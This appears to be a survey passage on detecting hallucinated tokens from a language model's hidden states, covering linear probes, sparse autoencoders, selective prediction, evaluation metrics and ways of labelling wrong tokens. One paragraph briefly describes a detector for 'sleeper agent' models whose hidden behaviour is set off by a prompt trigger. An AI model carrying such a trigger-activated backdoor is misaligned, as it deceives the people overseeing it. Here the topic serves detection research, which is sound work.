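# Detecting wrong outputs during text generation from a language model's internal features

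## Text generation, internal features and the option to refuse

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers to choose each token, and these numbers contain some information about whether the text is correct. Research on detecting errors during generation tries to use that information to give every token a score, which estimates the probability that the token is part of an error. If the token scores are accurate enough, a system could stop, or go back and try again, before a reader sees the error.

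Most automatic fact-checking of model output happens after the text is finished. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each one and then judge the claim. One sentence can yield tens of claims, and each claim needs several searches. This is too slow for a system that has to react during generation, which is one reason to use the model's internal features instead.

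### One step of generation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out how they produce text. Such a model assigns a probability to a whole sequence of tokens by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens, each one given all those before it:

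P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Autoregressive generation works through these factors from left to right.

Given the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was born in", a language model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which collects information from earlier positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at one position after one layer is called the hidden state. It is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

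After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position, here that of "in", and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these steps as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the last hidden state, LN the rescaling and W the vocabulary matrix. "Warsaw" might get 40%, "18" (the start of a year) 15% and "the" 10%. The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

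The hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, and the model computes it before the program chooses the next token. The model does this anyway to generate text, so a detector can read the state without recomputing it. Researchers also use measures based on low token probability as baselines, but a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that a token is wrong. As Obeso and colleagues point out, many different sequences can express essentially the same meaning. If "Warsaw" has a probability of 40%, the remaining 60% belongs to other continuations, and many of those may be just as true.

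### Reading a hidden state

The usual reading instrument is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) by Alain and Bengio, who wanted to know what the different layers of a network hold and found that simple classifiers did better the deeper they looked. A linear probe for errors is one line:

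p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w a list of weights of the same length and b a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. To find w and b, researchers collect hidden states from text already labeled correct or incorrect and adjust the weights until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

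Applying such a probe takes far less time than running the model. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), it takes under half a millisecond on hidden states with 2,048 to 5,120 entries, depending on the model. The same formula can be used for a whole answer or a single token, depending on which hidden state it is applied to. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a linear baseline that uses one hidden state per answer, taken either before the model starts writing the answer or after it has processed it. Obeso and colleagues apply their probe at every token.

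A linear probe can recover only what the hidden states encode linearly. A probe with several layers may recover more, but it may also learn to compute the property on its own, and then we learn less about the model from its accuracy. Even a very accurate linear probe shows only a correlation, which is not evidence that the model uses the information for its own predictions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this among the standing criticisms of the method, and Ferrando and colleagues make the same point.

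A probe that relies only on correlation can still be useful for detection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a safety filter needs the information to be present but does not need to explain the mechanism. Their example is a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector used a single direction in the hidden states, which can be derived from question-and-answer pairs unrelated to that behaviour, and separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. However, a probe may not transfer to new text if it has learned to detect something that merely accompanies errors in its training data, such as an obscure topic, and the new text lacks that correlation.

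A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the other common instrument. It answers a problem with the raw numbers: a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so its value is hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E turns the hidden state h into a much longer list z of feature activations, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder matrix D then approximates h as ĥ, with b and c as learned offsets. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the space of hidden states, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that feature is active on the token. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z). The squared term penalises differences between h and ĥ, and the λ term penalises activation,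 which pushes most of z to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) gives each feature its own threshold, below which it counts as off. Another variant keeps only the k largest entries, and Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters.

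The features have no labels, so a researcher describes each one from the text on which it is most active, and the description may be wrong. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) also copies the model's activations imperfectly, and in a poorly tuned SAE between 10% and 50% of the features may hardly ever activate. A subtler fault that matters for error detection is that a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one, so that the broader feature stays inactive even though its concept is present. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent.

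A small classifier can compute an error score from the SAE features z instead of the hidden state h. The features behind the score may then be interpretable, but the score may not be more accurate. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, say every such classifier should be compared with a probe on the original hidden states that is trained with the same information. In one comparison they discuss, a stronger baseline of this kind reduced the SAE's apparent advantage.

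### Answering only when confident

The oldest use of an uncertainty score is to decide when to refuse to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this "reject option" to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived the best rules for balancing mistakes against refusals. The approach is now called selective prediction. A selective system has a predictor, which produces an answer, and a selector, which decides whether to give it, usually by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold.

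Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those questions alone. If a system faces N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly and declines the rest, then, in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026),

coverage = (C + E) / N  and  risk = E / (C + E).

Coverage and risk mean little unless they are reported together. A system that always abstains makes no mistakes, but its coverage is zero and its risk is undefined. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score predicts errors well, also lowers risk, so each threshold gives one point on a risk–coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage.

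An early and striking result comes from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The team, at DeepMind, worked with a language model of 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. For each problem the model wrote 96 complete solutions. A separate reward model, itself a language model that the team had trained on human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct, scored the solutions and helped to select one. If the selected solution scored below a threshold, the system abstained. Answering everything, it got 14.1% of the final answers wrong. When it abstained on 30% of the problems the error rate on the rest fell to 2.7%, and at 50% it fell to 1.5%. (The paper's best error rate without abstention, 12.7%, belongs to a different model.)

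Refusing also withholds correct answers. If the system answered 1,000 problems, it would get 141 wrong. At 70% coverage, it answers 700 of them and gets about 19 wrong. The 300 answers it withholds therefore include about 122 wrong ones and 178 correct ones, so more than half of the refusals are unnecessary.

In this experiment, one model wrote 96 complete solutions, and a second model then judged them by reading them rather than by using internal features. The result shows how useful a good score is, but leaves open whether hidden states can supply one.

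More recent results show smaller improvements. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests self-verification, in which a model judges its own answer. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, self-verification had an error rate of 27.1% at 80% coverage, compared with 36.9% for a baseline that averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-verification reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summing the log-probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

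### Measuring a detector

Detection studies mostly report three other numbers. To illustrate them, suppose a detector has scored ten items, four of which are wrong.

| Item | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | wrong |
| B | 0.80 | wrong |
| C | 0.70 | correct |
| D | 0.60 | wrong |
| E | 0.50 | correct |
| F | 0.40 | correct |
| G | 0.30 | wrong |
| H | 0.20 | correct |
| I | 0.15 | correct |
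| J | 0.05 | correct |

With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags A, B, C and D. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, which is three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags, which is one out of six, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 also flags E, F and G, raising recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 50%. If the items were answers and the system withheld those flagged at 0.55, it would give 60% of its answers (coverage), and one in six of those would be wrong (risk), compared with four in ten if it withheld none.

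AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. The four errors and six correct items make 24 pairs. Errors A and B each score higher than all six correct items, D scores higher than five, and G higher than three. The error scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving all ten would leave it at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.55 would then flag nothing. A usable detector also needs a suitable threshold, which a high AUROC does not provide.

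By the same definitions, the 2022 reward model caught 122 of 141 wrong answers, a recall of about 87%, and held back 178 of 859 right ones, a false positive rate of about 21%. Human or automatic labelling also has a recall and a false positive rate. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label names, dates and other entities as true or false, and tested it on passages into which they had inserted known errors. The model found 729 of the 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A probe trained on such labels learns some of these mistakes.

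### From one answer to every token

Everything so far concerns a finished item: one answer, right or wrong, and one decision. Moving the check to every token changes four things.

In a multiple-choice test, one can compare the model's score for the correct letter with its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues do. Text generation has no fixed list of options. The sentence about Marie Curie can continue with a city, a country, a year or "a family of teachers", and no answer key lists the correct continuations in advance.

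A single token is often neither true nor false on its own. If the model writes "18" after "born in", the year can't be checked until the model writes the last digits. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, the label covers the whole phrase "born in 2002", although perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

Each token also depends on the tokens before it. Once the model has written "Paris" as Curie's birthplace, that word is part of the input for every later token, and the model may go on to describe a Parisian childhood. For maths solutions, Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. In ordinary prose, that rule would label many true sentences incorrect just because they follow a false one.

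Finally, the system makes its decision hundreds of times per answer instead of once, and each correct token is another chance for a false alarm.

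## Error signals on a single classification answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because the model answers with one letter, which can be checked against an answer key. In October 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used such questions to test whether SAE features predict errors, and then whether changing a feature corrects them. They tested Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on eight datasets, covering topics such as school science, medicine and common misconceptions.

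### The logit margin

One letter can correspond to several tokens, such as "B" with and without a space in front, so the team first combined the logits g(v) of these tokens at the answer position into one score per letter:

z(letter) = log Σ exp(g(v)), summed over the tokens v that stand for the letter

The margin m compares two of these scores:

m = z(correct letter) − z(strongest wrong letter)

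Suppose B is correct and the scores are 6.1 for A, 8.0 for B, 9.5 for C and 5.0 for D. The margin is 8.0 − 9.5 = −1.5. The model answers C, which has about 4.5 times the probability of B. A positive margin means the answer is correct. The margin is useful for experiments because it also changes with small shifts towards or away from the correct letter, even when the answer stays the same. A deployed system can't compute it because doing so requires the answer key.

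The two models were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Averaged over the datasets, the smaller model answered 43.8% of the test prompts correctly and the larger one 58.6%. The smaller model gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 70% in 52.0% of all cases, and the larger one did so in 39.3%, which is more than nine in ten of each model's errors. A rule that flagged only answers below 70% probability would have missed these errors, leaving room for a better signal.

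### What the features predict

The team read SAE features at two layers of each model and at six positions in the text. Most positions are spans of many tokens, and a feature may be active on several of them, so the team used max-pooling, which keeps only the feature's highest value in the span. If a feature has the values 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4 on four tokens, its value for the span is 2.1. This gives one number per feature and span, but it discards where in the span the feature was active, which a score for each token would need.

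The team then trained one logistic regression for each combination of dataset, model, layer, SAE size, position and answering style. Each regression used up to 1,000 features to separate wrong answers from correct ones. The team used about 60% of the questions for training and 20% for the final test.

| Position of the features | Mean AUROC, wrong against correct |
|---|---|
| Final token of the prompt | 0.715 |
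| Question | 0.569 |
| All answer options | 0.662 |
| Reasoning written by the model | 0.740 |
| Text of the correct option | 0.746 |
| Text of the strongest wrong option | 0.694 |

The signals in the last two rows require the answer key, so they are only diagnostic. The figure for the model's own reasoning is also less useful than it looks, because in half of those runs the model wrote the answer letter before explaining it. This leaves the final token of the prompt as the best position before the answer. The AUROC there averages 0.715 across the datasets, ranging from 0.865 on HaluEval, where the model picks the answer that a given passage supports, to 0.630 on FEVER, where it judges claims without evidence.

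Some of this signal reflects uncertainty over the answer. The same features explained about 29% of the variance in entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the answer letters, but only about 12% of the variance in the margin. They still distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers, with a mean AUROC of 0.739.

### Artifact controls

A classifier can predict errors from features that have nothing to do with the facts. If a model makes more mistakes when the prompt ends in "Final answer:" than when it ends in "Answer:", a feature that responds to the wording will predict errors. To find such features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented every question in three templates and in several answer orders, and measured four kinds of dependence:

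- Option letter. They compared the same question and template across answer orders, and measured how much of a feature's variation depends on which letter is correct.
- Prompt template. They held the question and the answer order fixed and measured how much the feature changes with the template.
- Answer order. They measured how much of the variation remains among prompts that differ only in the order of the options.
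- Text content. They took the feature's strongest association with text length, number of options, question category, similarity between the options or the general vocabulary of the question.

They converted each result to a percentile among the features in the same setting. A feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four percentiles, and the feature fails if this risk exceeds 0.80. A risk of 0.90 means that the feature depends on one of these factors more strongly than 90% of the other features do, not that it has a 90% probability of being an artifact. Because the test is relative, it always rejects many features. If the four percentiles were independent, 59% of features would exceed 0.80 on at least one (1 − 0.8⁴).

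The option-letter control is also strict because it would reject a feature that represents "the answer is A", even though the model may need that feature to answer correctly.

Excluding the two positions that require the answer key, the team started with 81,304 features. Only 2,205 passed the artifact test and other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets. The team then used direct logit attribution to choose 55 of the best 300 for experiments. This method multiplies a feature's activation by the match between its decoder direction and the difference between two letters' vectors in the vocabulary matrix. The result estimates how far the feature pushes the output towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one, ignoring the effects of later layers. Of these 55 features, 26 were still labelled as possible artifacts or as specific to a topic or format.

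### Changing the features

If a feature causes wrong answers, changing it should change the answer. The team edited one feature at a time in the hidden state h:

h′ = h + (target − a)·d

Here a is the feature's current activation and d is its decoder direction. The team set the target to zero, the feature's average activation, or its current activation plus one, two or four standard deviations. They made all five edits to each feature on each of up to ten test prompts where it was most active. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active features.

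| Position of the edit | Features | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Mean size of change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Selected | 0.189% | 0.158% | 0.187 |
| Question and options | Random | 0.058% | 0.089% | 0.146 |
| Final prompt token | Selected | 0.159% | 0.723% | 0.154 |
| Final prompt token | Random | 0.347% | 0.462% | 0.237 |

Editing the selected features in the question and the options corrected about three times as many wrong answers as editing random ones, a difference of 0.132 percentage points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.257). More than 41,000 edits to the selected features corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong.

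The 35 corrections are not independent, because five edits of one feature on one prompt count as five events. They come from 14 pairs of feature and prompt. Of the 8,256 selected pairs, 14 (0.17%) produced a correction, compared with 8 of the 5,709 random pairs (0.14%). Both totals include prompts that the model had already answered correctly. The apparent advantage of the selected pairs therefore depends heavily on whether one counts edits or pairs.

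The features predicted errors better at the final prompt token than at the question or the options, but editing the selected features there moved the margin less than editing random ones. Changing the template or the answer order could also reverse the direction of the effects. The features have some influence on which letter the model prefers, but these edits are not a usable way to correct errors.

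### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Question difficulty is the simplest explanation for a feature that predicts errors without causing them. For example, a feature may respond to obscure medical terms, and the model may often be wrong about obscure medicine. The feature would then predict errors, but switching it off would not supply the missing knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that already included difficulty, but they still distinguished the correct answer from the incorrect one when the question was the same.

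Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical version of the problem. Take a hidden state with two entries that are always equal, (x, x), and an output that depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, and its weight implies that raising this entry by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising only the first entry has no effect. Ordinary text cannot reveal this, because it never makes the two entries differ. Their general result is that if an edit moves the hidden state in a direction that does not occur in the data, the data alone do not determine even the sign of the effect.

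One study tested how well linear probes and gradients predict a feature's effect on a model's answer. It used four language models of up to 9 billion parameters and tasks such as naming capitals and completing simple sums. The researchers set individual features to zero and checked whether the probability of the answer rose or fell. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in 17–35% of cases. This is worse than a coin toss mainly because a prediction of "no change" counted as wrong, and the probe read only the final position, where many of the features are never active. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the hidden state, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. The experiments measured the probability of a given answer rather than errors, but the difference between correlation and effect matters for any feature that researchers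 find through correlation.

Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that a model may use a feature and still give the same answer without it, because another pathway carries the same information. An edit can also succeed through a pathway that the unedited model doesn't use. The low correction rates in the multiple-choice experiments are therefore weak evidence about how the models produce errors, but good evidence that editing a single feature rarely fixes an error. A detector that only flags errors needs just a correlation that holds on new text, so the artifact controls matter for detection too.

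### HalluSAE

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about causes, describing hallucination (plausible but incorrect content) as a sudden transition inside the model, like a phase transition in physics. Its detector for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model with 42 layers, has three stages.

The first stage looks for the layers where the transition happens. It defines the "energy" of a state as the squared distance between its SAE features and the average SAE features of factual answers. The difference in energy between hallucinated and factual answers was close to zero up to layer 22 and then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. Factual answers would be expected to lie closer to the average in any case, because it is computed from them. The second stage ranks the features in those layers by direct logit attribution, which here measures how much each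 feature pushes the model towards the wrong token and away from the correct one. It keeps the top 100 of the 131,072 features in the dictionary. The third stage trains a logistic regression on the activations of those 100 features.

On 360 test answers from HaluEval, half of them hallucinated, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.844 for the best earlier method tested. On 4,000 answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which it had not seen in training, it reached 0.804, compared with 0.789. Answers average about five tokens in HaluEval and one or two words in TriviaQA, so the task is still close to judging a single item.

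Chen and colleagues call the selected features causally responsible for hallucinations, but their evidence consists of attribution scores and detection results. They mention editing the features only as a promising direction. They also report some results inconsistently. The AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.80 in the main results and 0.84 in an appendix, and the AUROC for randomly selected features is 0.68 in one place and 0.62 in another.

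Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE to their multiple-choice questions, and the adapted version predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.775. A classifier with 100 randomly chosen active features reached 0.761, so HalluSAE's method of selecting features added little. Of the 711 features the adapted classifier used, 679 (95.5%) failed the artifact test in every setting where it had selected them. Editing a sample of them changed the margin by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for random features, but corrected about the same share of wrong answers (0.33% and 0.35%).

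The failure rate of 95.5% is well above the 59% expected from four independent percentiles, but part of the excess may come from how HalluSAE selects features. It chooses features that push the output from one answer token to another. In a multiple-choice test those tokens are letters, so the selected features are likely to depend on the option letter, which is one of the things the artifact test penalises. The selected features were also active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the comparison features.

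The experiment was not a replication of HalluSAE. The team used the same two layers per model as in the rest of their study instead of repeating the search for the transition layers, the models were smaller, and the answers were letters instead of short written text. The full method may find better features on its own task. Still, the small advantage over random features is a reason for caution, as are experiments cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), in which classifiers on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression. Both baselines in the multiple-choice study consist of SAE features, so the study doesn't show whether a probe on the hidden state would have beaten 0.715.

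### Withholding or reversing an answer

Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, tested two ways of acting on a predicted error in legal questions with two possible answers. One task was to predict whether India's Supreme Court would accept or reject a bail appeal, and the other was to predict whether the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights showed a violation. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered in one word. The team took the output of the feedforward or attention blocks at the first generated token, in most versions averaged over three neighbouring layers, and trained a small neural network on it to predict whether the answer was correct. If the network predicted an error, the system either withheld the answer ("refrain") or gave the opposite one ("reverse").

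The best result with refusals came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Indian cases. The model alone was right 54.84% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When the system could refuse to answer, its accuracy was 84.52%, but it answered only 43.44% of the cases. When it reversed answers instead, it answered every case with an accuracy of 74.85%.

The study calls the detector's recall its "gain" (85.25% here) and its false positive rate its "cost" (34.14%). In 1,000 cases, the model would answer about 548 correctly and 452 wrongly. The detector would flag about 385 of the wrong answers and 187 of the correct ones. If the system withholds all 572 flagged answers, it gives 428 answers, of which 361 are correct. If it reverses them instead, the 385 wrong answers become correct and the 187 correct ones become wrong, for a total of 746 correct answers.

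The false alarm rate is surprisingly high for a detector that had an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out training data. One possible reason is that 62% of the appeals in the training data were rejected, compared with only half of those in the test data. Other combinations did much worse. For Qwen on the European cases, one detector caught 79% of the errors but also flagged 57% of the correct answers. The results table may contain mistakes, since two different detectors for Llama have identical values in every column for the European cases.

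It is also unclear how much these detectors rely on the model's own error signal. They were trained on thousands of decided cases, and when there are only two possible answers, the model's answer and whether it is wrong together determine the court's decision. A detector could therefore learn to predict the decision directly from the case information in the hidden states. A classifier trained on the decisions themselves would have been a useful comparison, but the study compares its systems only with the unaided models. On the European test cases, always answering "violation" would be right 66% of the time, compared with 54–61% for the three unaided models and 75% for the best reversing system.

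Reversal works here because rejecting one of two answers leaves only the other. It improves accuracy whenever more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, and in the Llama example 67% are. With k possible answers, replacing a flagged answer with a random choice from the other k − 1 improves accuracy only if more than (k − 1)/k of the flagged answers are wrong. For four options that threshold is 75%, so a detector with the same 67% would make the results worse. Santra and colleagues therefore limit reversal to binary tasks and suggest asking the model again, with more detail in the prompt, when there are more classes. In free text, flagging "Paris" as Marie Curie's birthplace does not identify "Warsaw" as the correct answer.

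### The step to generated text

The multiple-choice study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues has the same limit. They looked for predictors of error among features from the models' written reasoning, but they edited features only in the prompt, where all tokens are known in advance. Testing features in the written reasoning would require edits at each step as the model writes, which their method for fixed spans could not do. They leave free-form wrong answers to future work because their measurements compare logits across a limited set of answers.

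## What makes a generated answer wrong, and which tokens carry the error

A detector for wrong tokens learns from text in which someone has already marked the wrong tokens. Deciding which ones to mark is difficult even in a single short sentence:

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876 and won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry."

This sentence contains two errors. Curie was born in 1867, and her 1903 prize was in Physics. If the model writes the birth year as two tokens, "18" and "76", only "76" is wrong. The prize error is harder to locate. Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1911, so changing either "Chemistry" to "Physics" or "1903" to "1911" would correct it.

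### Wrong by what standard

Studies judge generated text against real-world facts, a source the user supplied, or a reference answer. A fact-checker would normally check the Curie sentence against her biography. But if a user asks the model to summarise a museum leaflet that misprints her birth year as 1876, then "1876" is correct according to the leaflet and "1867" is unsupported. Researchers use "hallucination" for both factual errors and claims the source doesn't support, so a detector trained on one kind of label may be of little use for the other.

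Whether an output counts as wrong against a reference answer depends on how one compares the two texts. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) describes a competition whose annotators judged whether the reference entails the model's output, meaning that the output must be true if the reference is true. If the reference is "Curie was born in Warsaw", the output "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" fails this test because the reference doesn't include the year.

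A source may also lack the information needed to check a statement. The datasets described below usually count a statement as hallucinated if the checker could neither confirm nor refute it, so some true but obscure statements are labeled wrong. Disputed facts cause a similar problem. One reference work may describe Curie as a Polish physicist and another as a French one, but a yes-or-no label for "French" doesn't record that disagreement.

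Paraphrase matters most when a program compares the answer with a reference. A string match for "1867" accepts "born in 1867", but it also accepts the wrong answer "born in 1876, not 1867" and rejects the correct answer "born two years after the American Civil War ended". A second language model used as a judge can recognise the paraphrase, but it can also make mistakes.

Such labeling mistakes can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose a string match wrongly rejects many long answers because they phrase the fact in unexpected ways. A detector that uses the highest token score in the answer tends to score long answers higher because they have more tokens. It would then appear to detect errors, even though its scores mostly reflect answer length.

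Filtering the test questions may also make a detector score higher than it would in ordinary use. For their trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues had a model write five answers to each question and a judge model grade them. They kept only questions with five correct or five incorrect answers. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

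### From the response to the token

The unit of judgment also changes the result. For the Curie sentence, the possible judgments look like this:

| Unit | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Response | Wrong |
| Claim | "born in Warsaw" true, "born in 1876" false, "won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" false |
| Entity | "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" correct, "1876" wrong, "1903" or "Chemistry" wrong |
| Token | "76" wrong, "18" open to dispute, at least one token of the prize wrong |

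Judging the whole response is easiest, but in a long answer it barely helps in deciding where to interrupt. Judging individual claims is more informative, but the number of claims depends on how finely one divides the sentence. For example, one could split the part about the prize into "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Both statements are true, so the error disappears, and three of four claims are now true (75%), compared with one of three in the table (33%).

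The prize is an example of a relational error, a false connection between real things. An invented name or court case is easier to handle because the error is in the words themselves. Obeso and colleagues chose to check entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries in the text and a checker can verify it as soon as it appears. They argue that incorrect claims typically contain an invented or misused entity, but they say relational errors are the main limit of this approach.

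### Turning text into claims and back

Two widely used methods for checking long answers, FActScore from 2023 and SAFE from 2024, split an answer into claims and check each one. FActScore breaks a generated biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. It compares each fact with the person's Wikipedia page and labels it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of supported facts. SAFE searches the web for evidence instead, so it isn't limited to one page about one person.

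Both methods rewrite the text, which is a problem for token labeling. Such a method might produce the claim "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" from the Curie sentence. This string doesn't appear in the original, where her name is in the first half and the prize is in the second. The checker can find the claim false, but this doesn't identify which of the original tokens are wrong. A system that uses claims also has to wait until the model finishes the sentence.

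*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee et al., 2025) introduces rules for mapping FActScore's facts back onto the text. In one example, a biography says a man was born on March 9, 1941 in Ramos Mejia. FActScore splits this into two short sentences, a true one about the date and a false one about the place.

The two facts have the same structure, so each label goes to the words that differ. "March 9, 1941" is correct and "Ramos Mejia" is wrong. Words that the facts share, and neutral words such as "he" and "in", count as correct. If a fact has no similar partner, its label goes to the most informative part of the sentence. GPT-4o applied these rules, and the team checked and corrected its labels.

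These rules work well for dates and places of birth, but they give no clear answer for the Curie prize, where "1903" and "Chemistry" are about equally informative.

The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 units, of which 15% are labelled as hallucinated. FActScore's "irrelevant" facts, 8.3% of the total, also count as false. Yeh and colleagues call the units entities, but they include verbs, prepositions and commas. *Enoki* (2026), a later study of hallucination detection, describes them more precisely as entities, predicates and phrase groups. A detector can therefore achieve a high AUROC on these labels partly by giving commas and prepositions low scores, without being good at distinguishing true names from false ones.

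Words late in a sentence are also labelled as hallucinated more often, at 36% of the last six words compared with 9% of the first six. Models may make more mistakes there because facts about a person usually come after the verb. But part of the difference probably comes from the labelling rules, which count the subject's name as correct, and the name often comes first.

A method can avoid the mapping problem by keeping each fact tied to its words. *Enoki* does this and reports an AUROC of 0.797 on HalluEntity for its version with a language model, compared with 0.671 for the best of three older fact-extraction tools. The older tools may also extract worse facts, so the difference can't be attributed to keeping positions alone.

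### Three definitions of a wrong token

Even when the facts are settled, there are at least three ways to define a wrong token. They give different results for the Curie sentence, and each fails in some cases.

The most common definition uses membership of a false span. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, and every token in a span that is labelled false counts as wrong:

yᵢ = 1 if token i lies in a false span, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

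If the false span is "1876", this definition labels both "18" and "76" as wrong. Its main advantage is that people and models can produce the labels by marking text. Its weakness is that the span may be longer than the error. A detector trained on these labels should give "18" a high score in "1876" and a low score in the correct "1867", although the text up to that point is identical. At "18", the detector therefore has to predict an error that the model has not made yet. The definition also works poorly for relational errors, because the labeller has to choose between "1903", "Chemistry" and the whole phrase.

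Another definition looks for the first token after which no correct completion remains. With y₁ … yₜ for the first t tokens of the answer, this is

t* = the smallest t for which no correct answer begins with y₁ … yₜ.

For the Curie sentence, t* is the position of "76". After "18" the model could still have written "67", but after "76" the year can no longer be correct. The definition gives a precise position that doesn't depend on how much text an annotator marks, though it does depend on how the model divides text into tokens. If each digit is a separate token, the wrong token is the "7" after "18", because the correct year has a "6" there.

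Which token is wrong also depends on word order, even when the false relation is the same. In "won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the wrong token is "Chemistry", because the phrase could still have ended correctly with "Physics". In "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903", the wrong part is the year, because "1911" would have been correct.

In the full sentence, however, the definition can't locate the error about the prize, because no correct completion remains once the model has written "1876". One can apply the definition to each claim separately, but this brings back the problem of dividing the text into claims. The definition also needs a strict rule for what counts as correct. The model could continue "in 1876, according to a misprint in a museum leaflet", and the finished sentence might then be true. If such continuations count, hardly any token rules out a correct answer.

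The remaining definition replaces "possible" with "probable". Let V(t) be the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues from the first t tokens:

V(t) = P(final answer correct | question, y₁ … yₜ)

The fall at token t is then

D(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t).

A large positive D(t) means that this token made a correct answer much less likely. V(t) can be estimated by having the model write N continuations from the same point and calculating the share that end in a correct answer.

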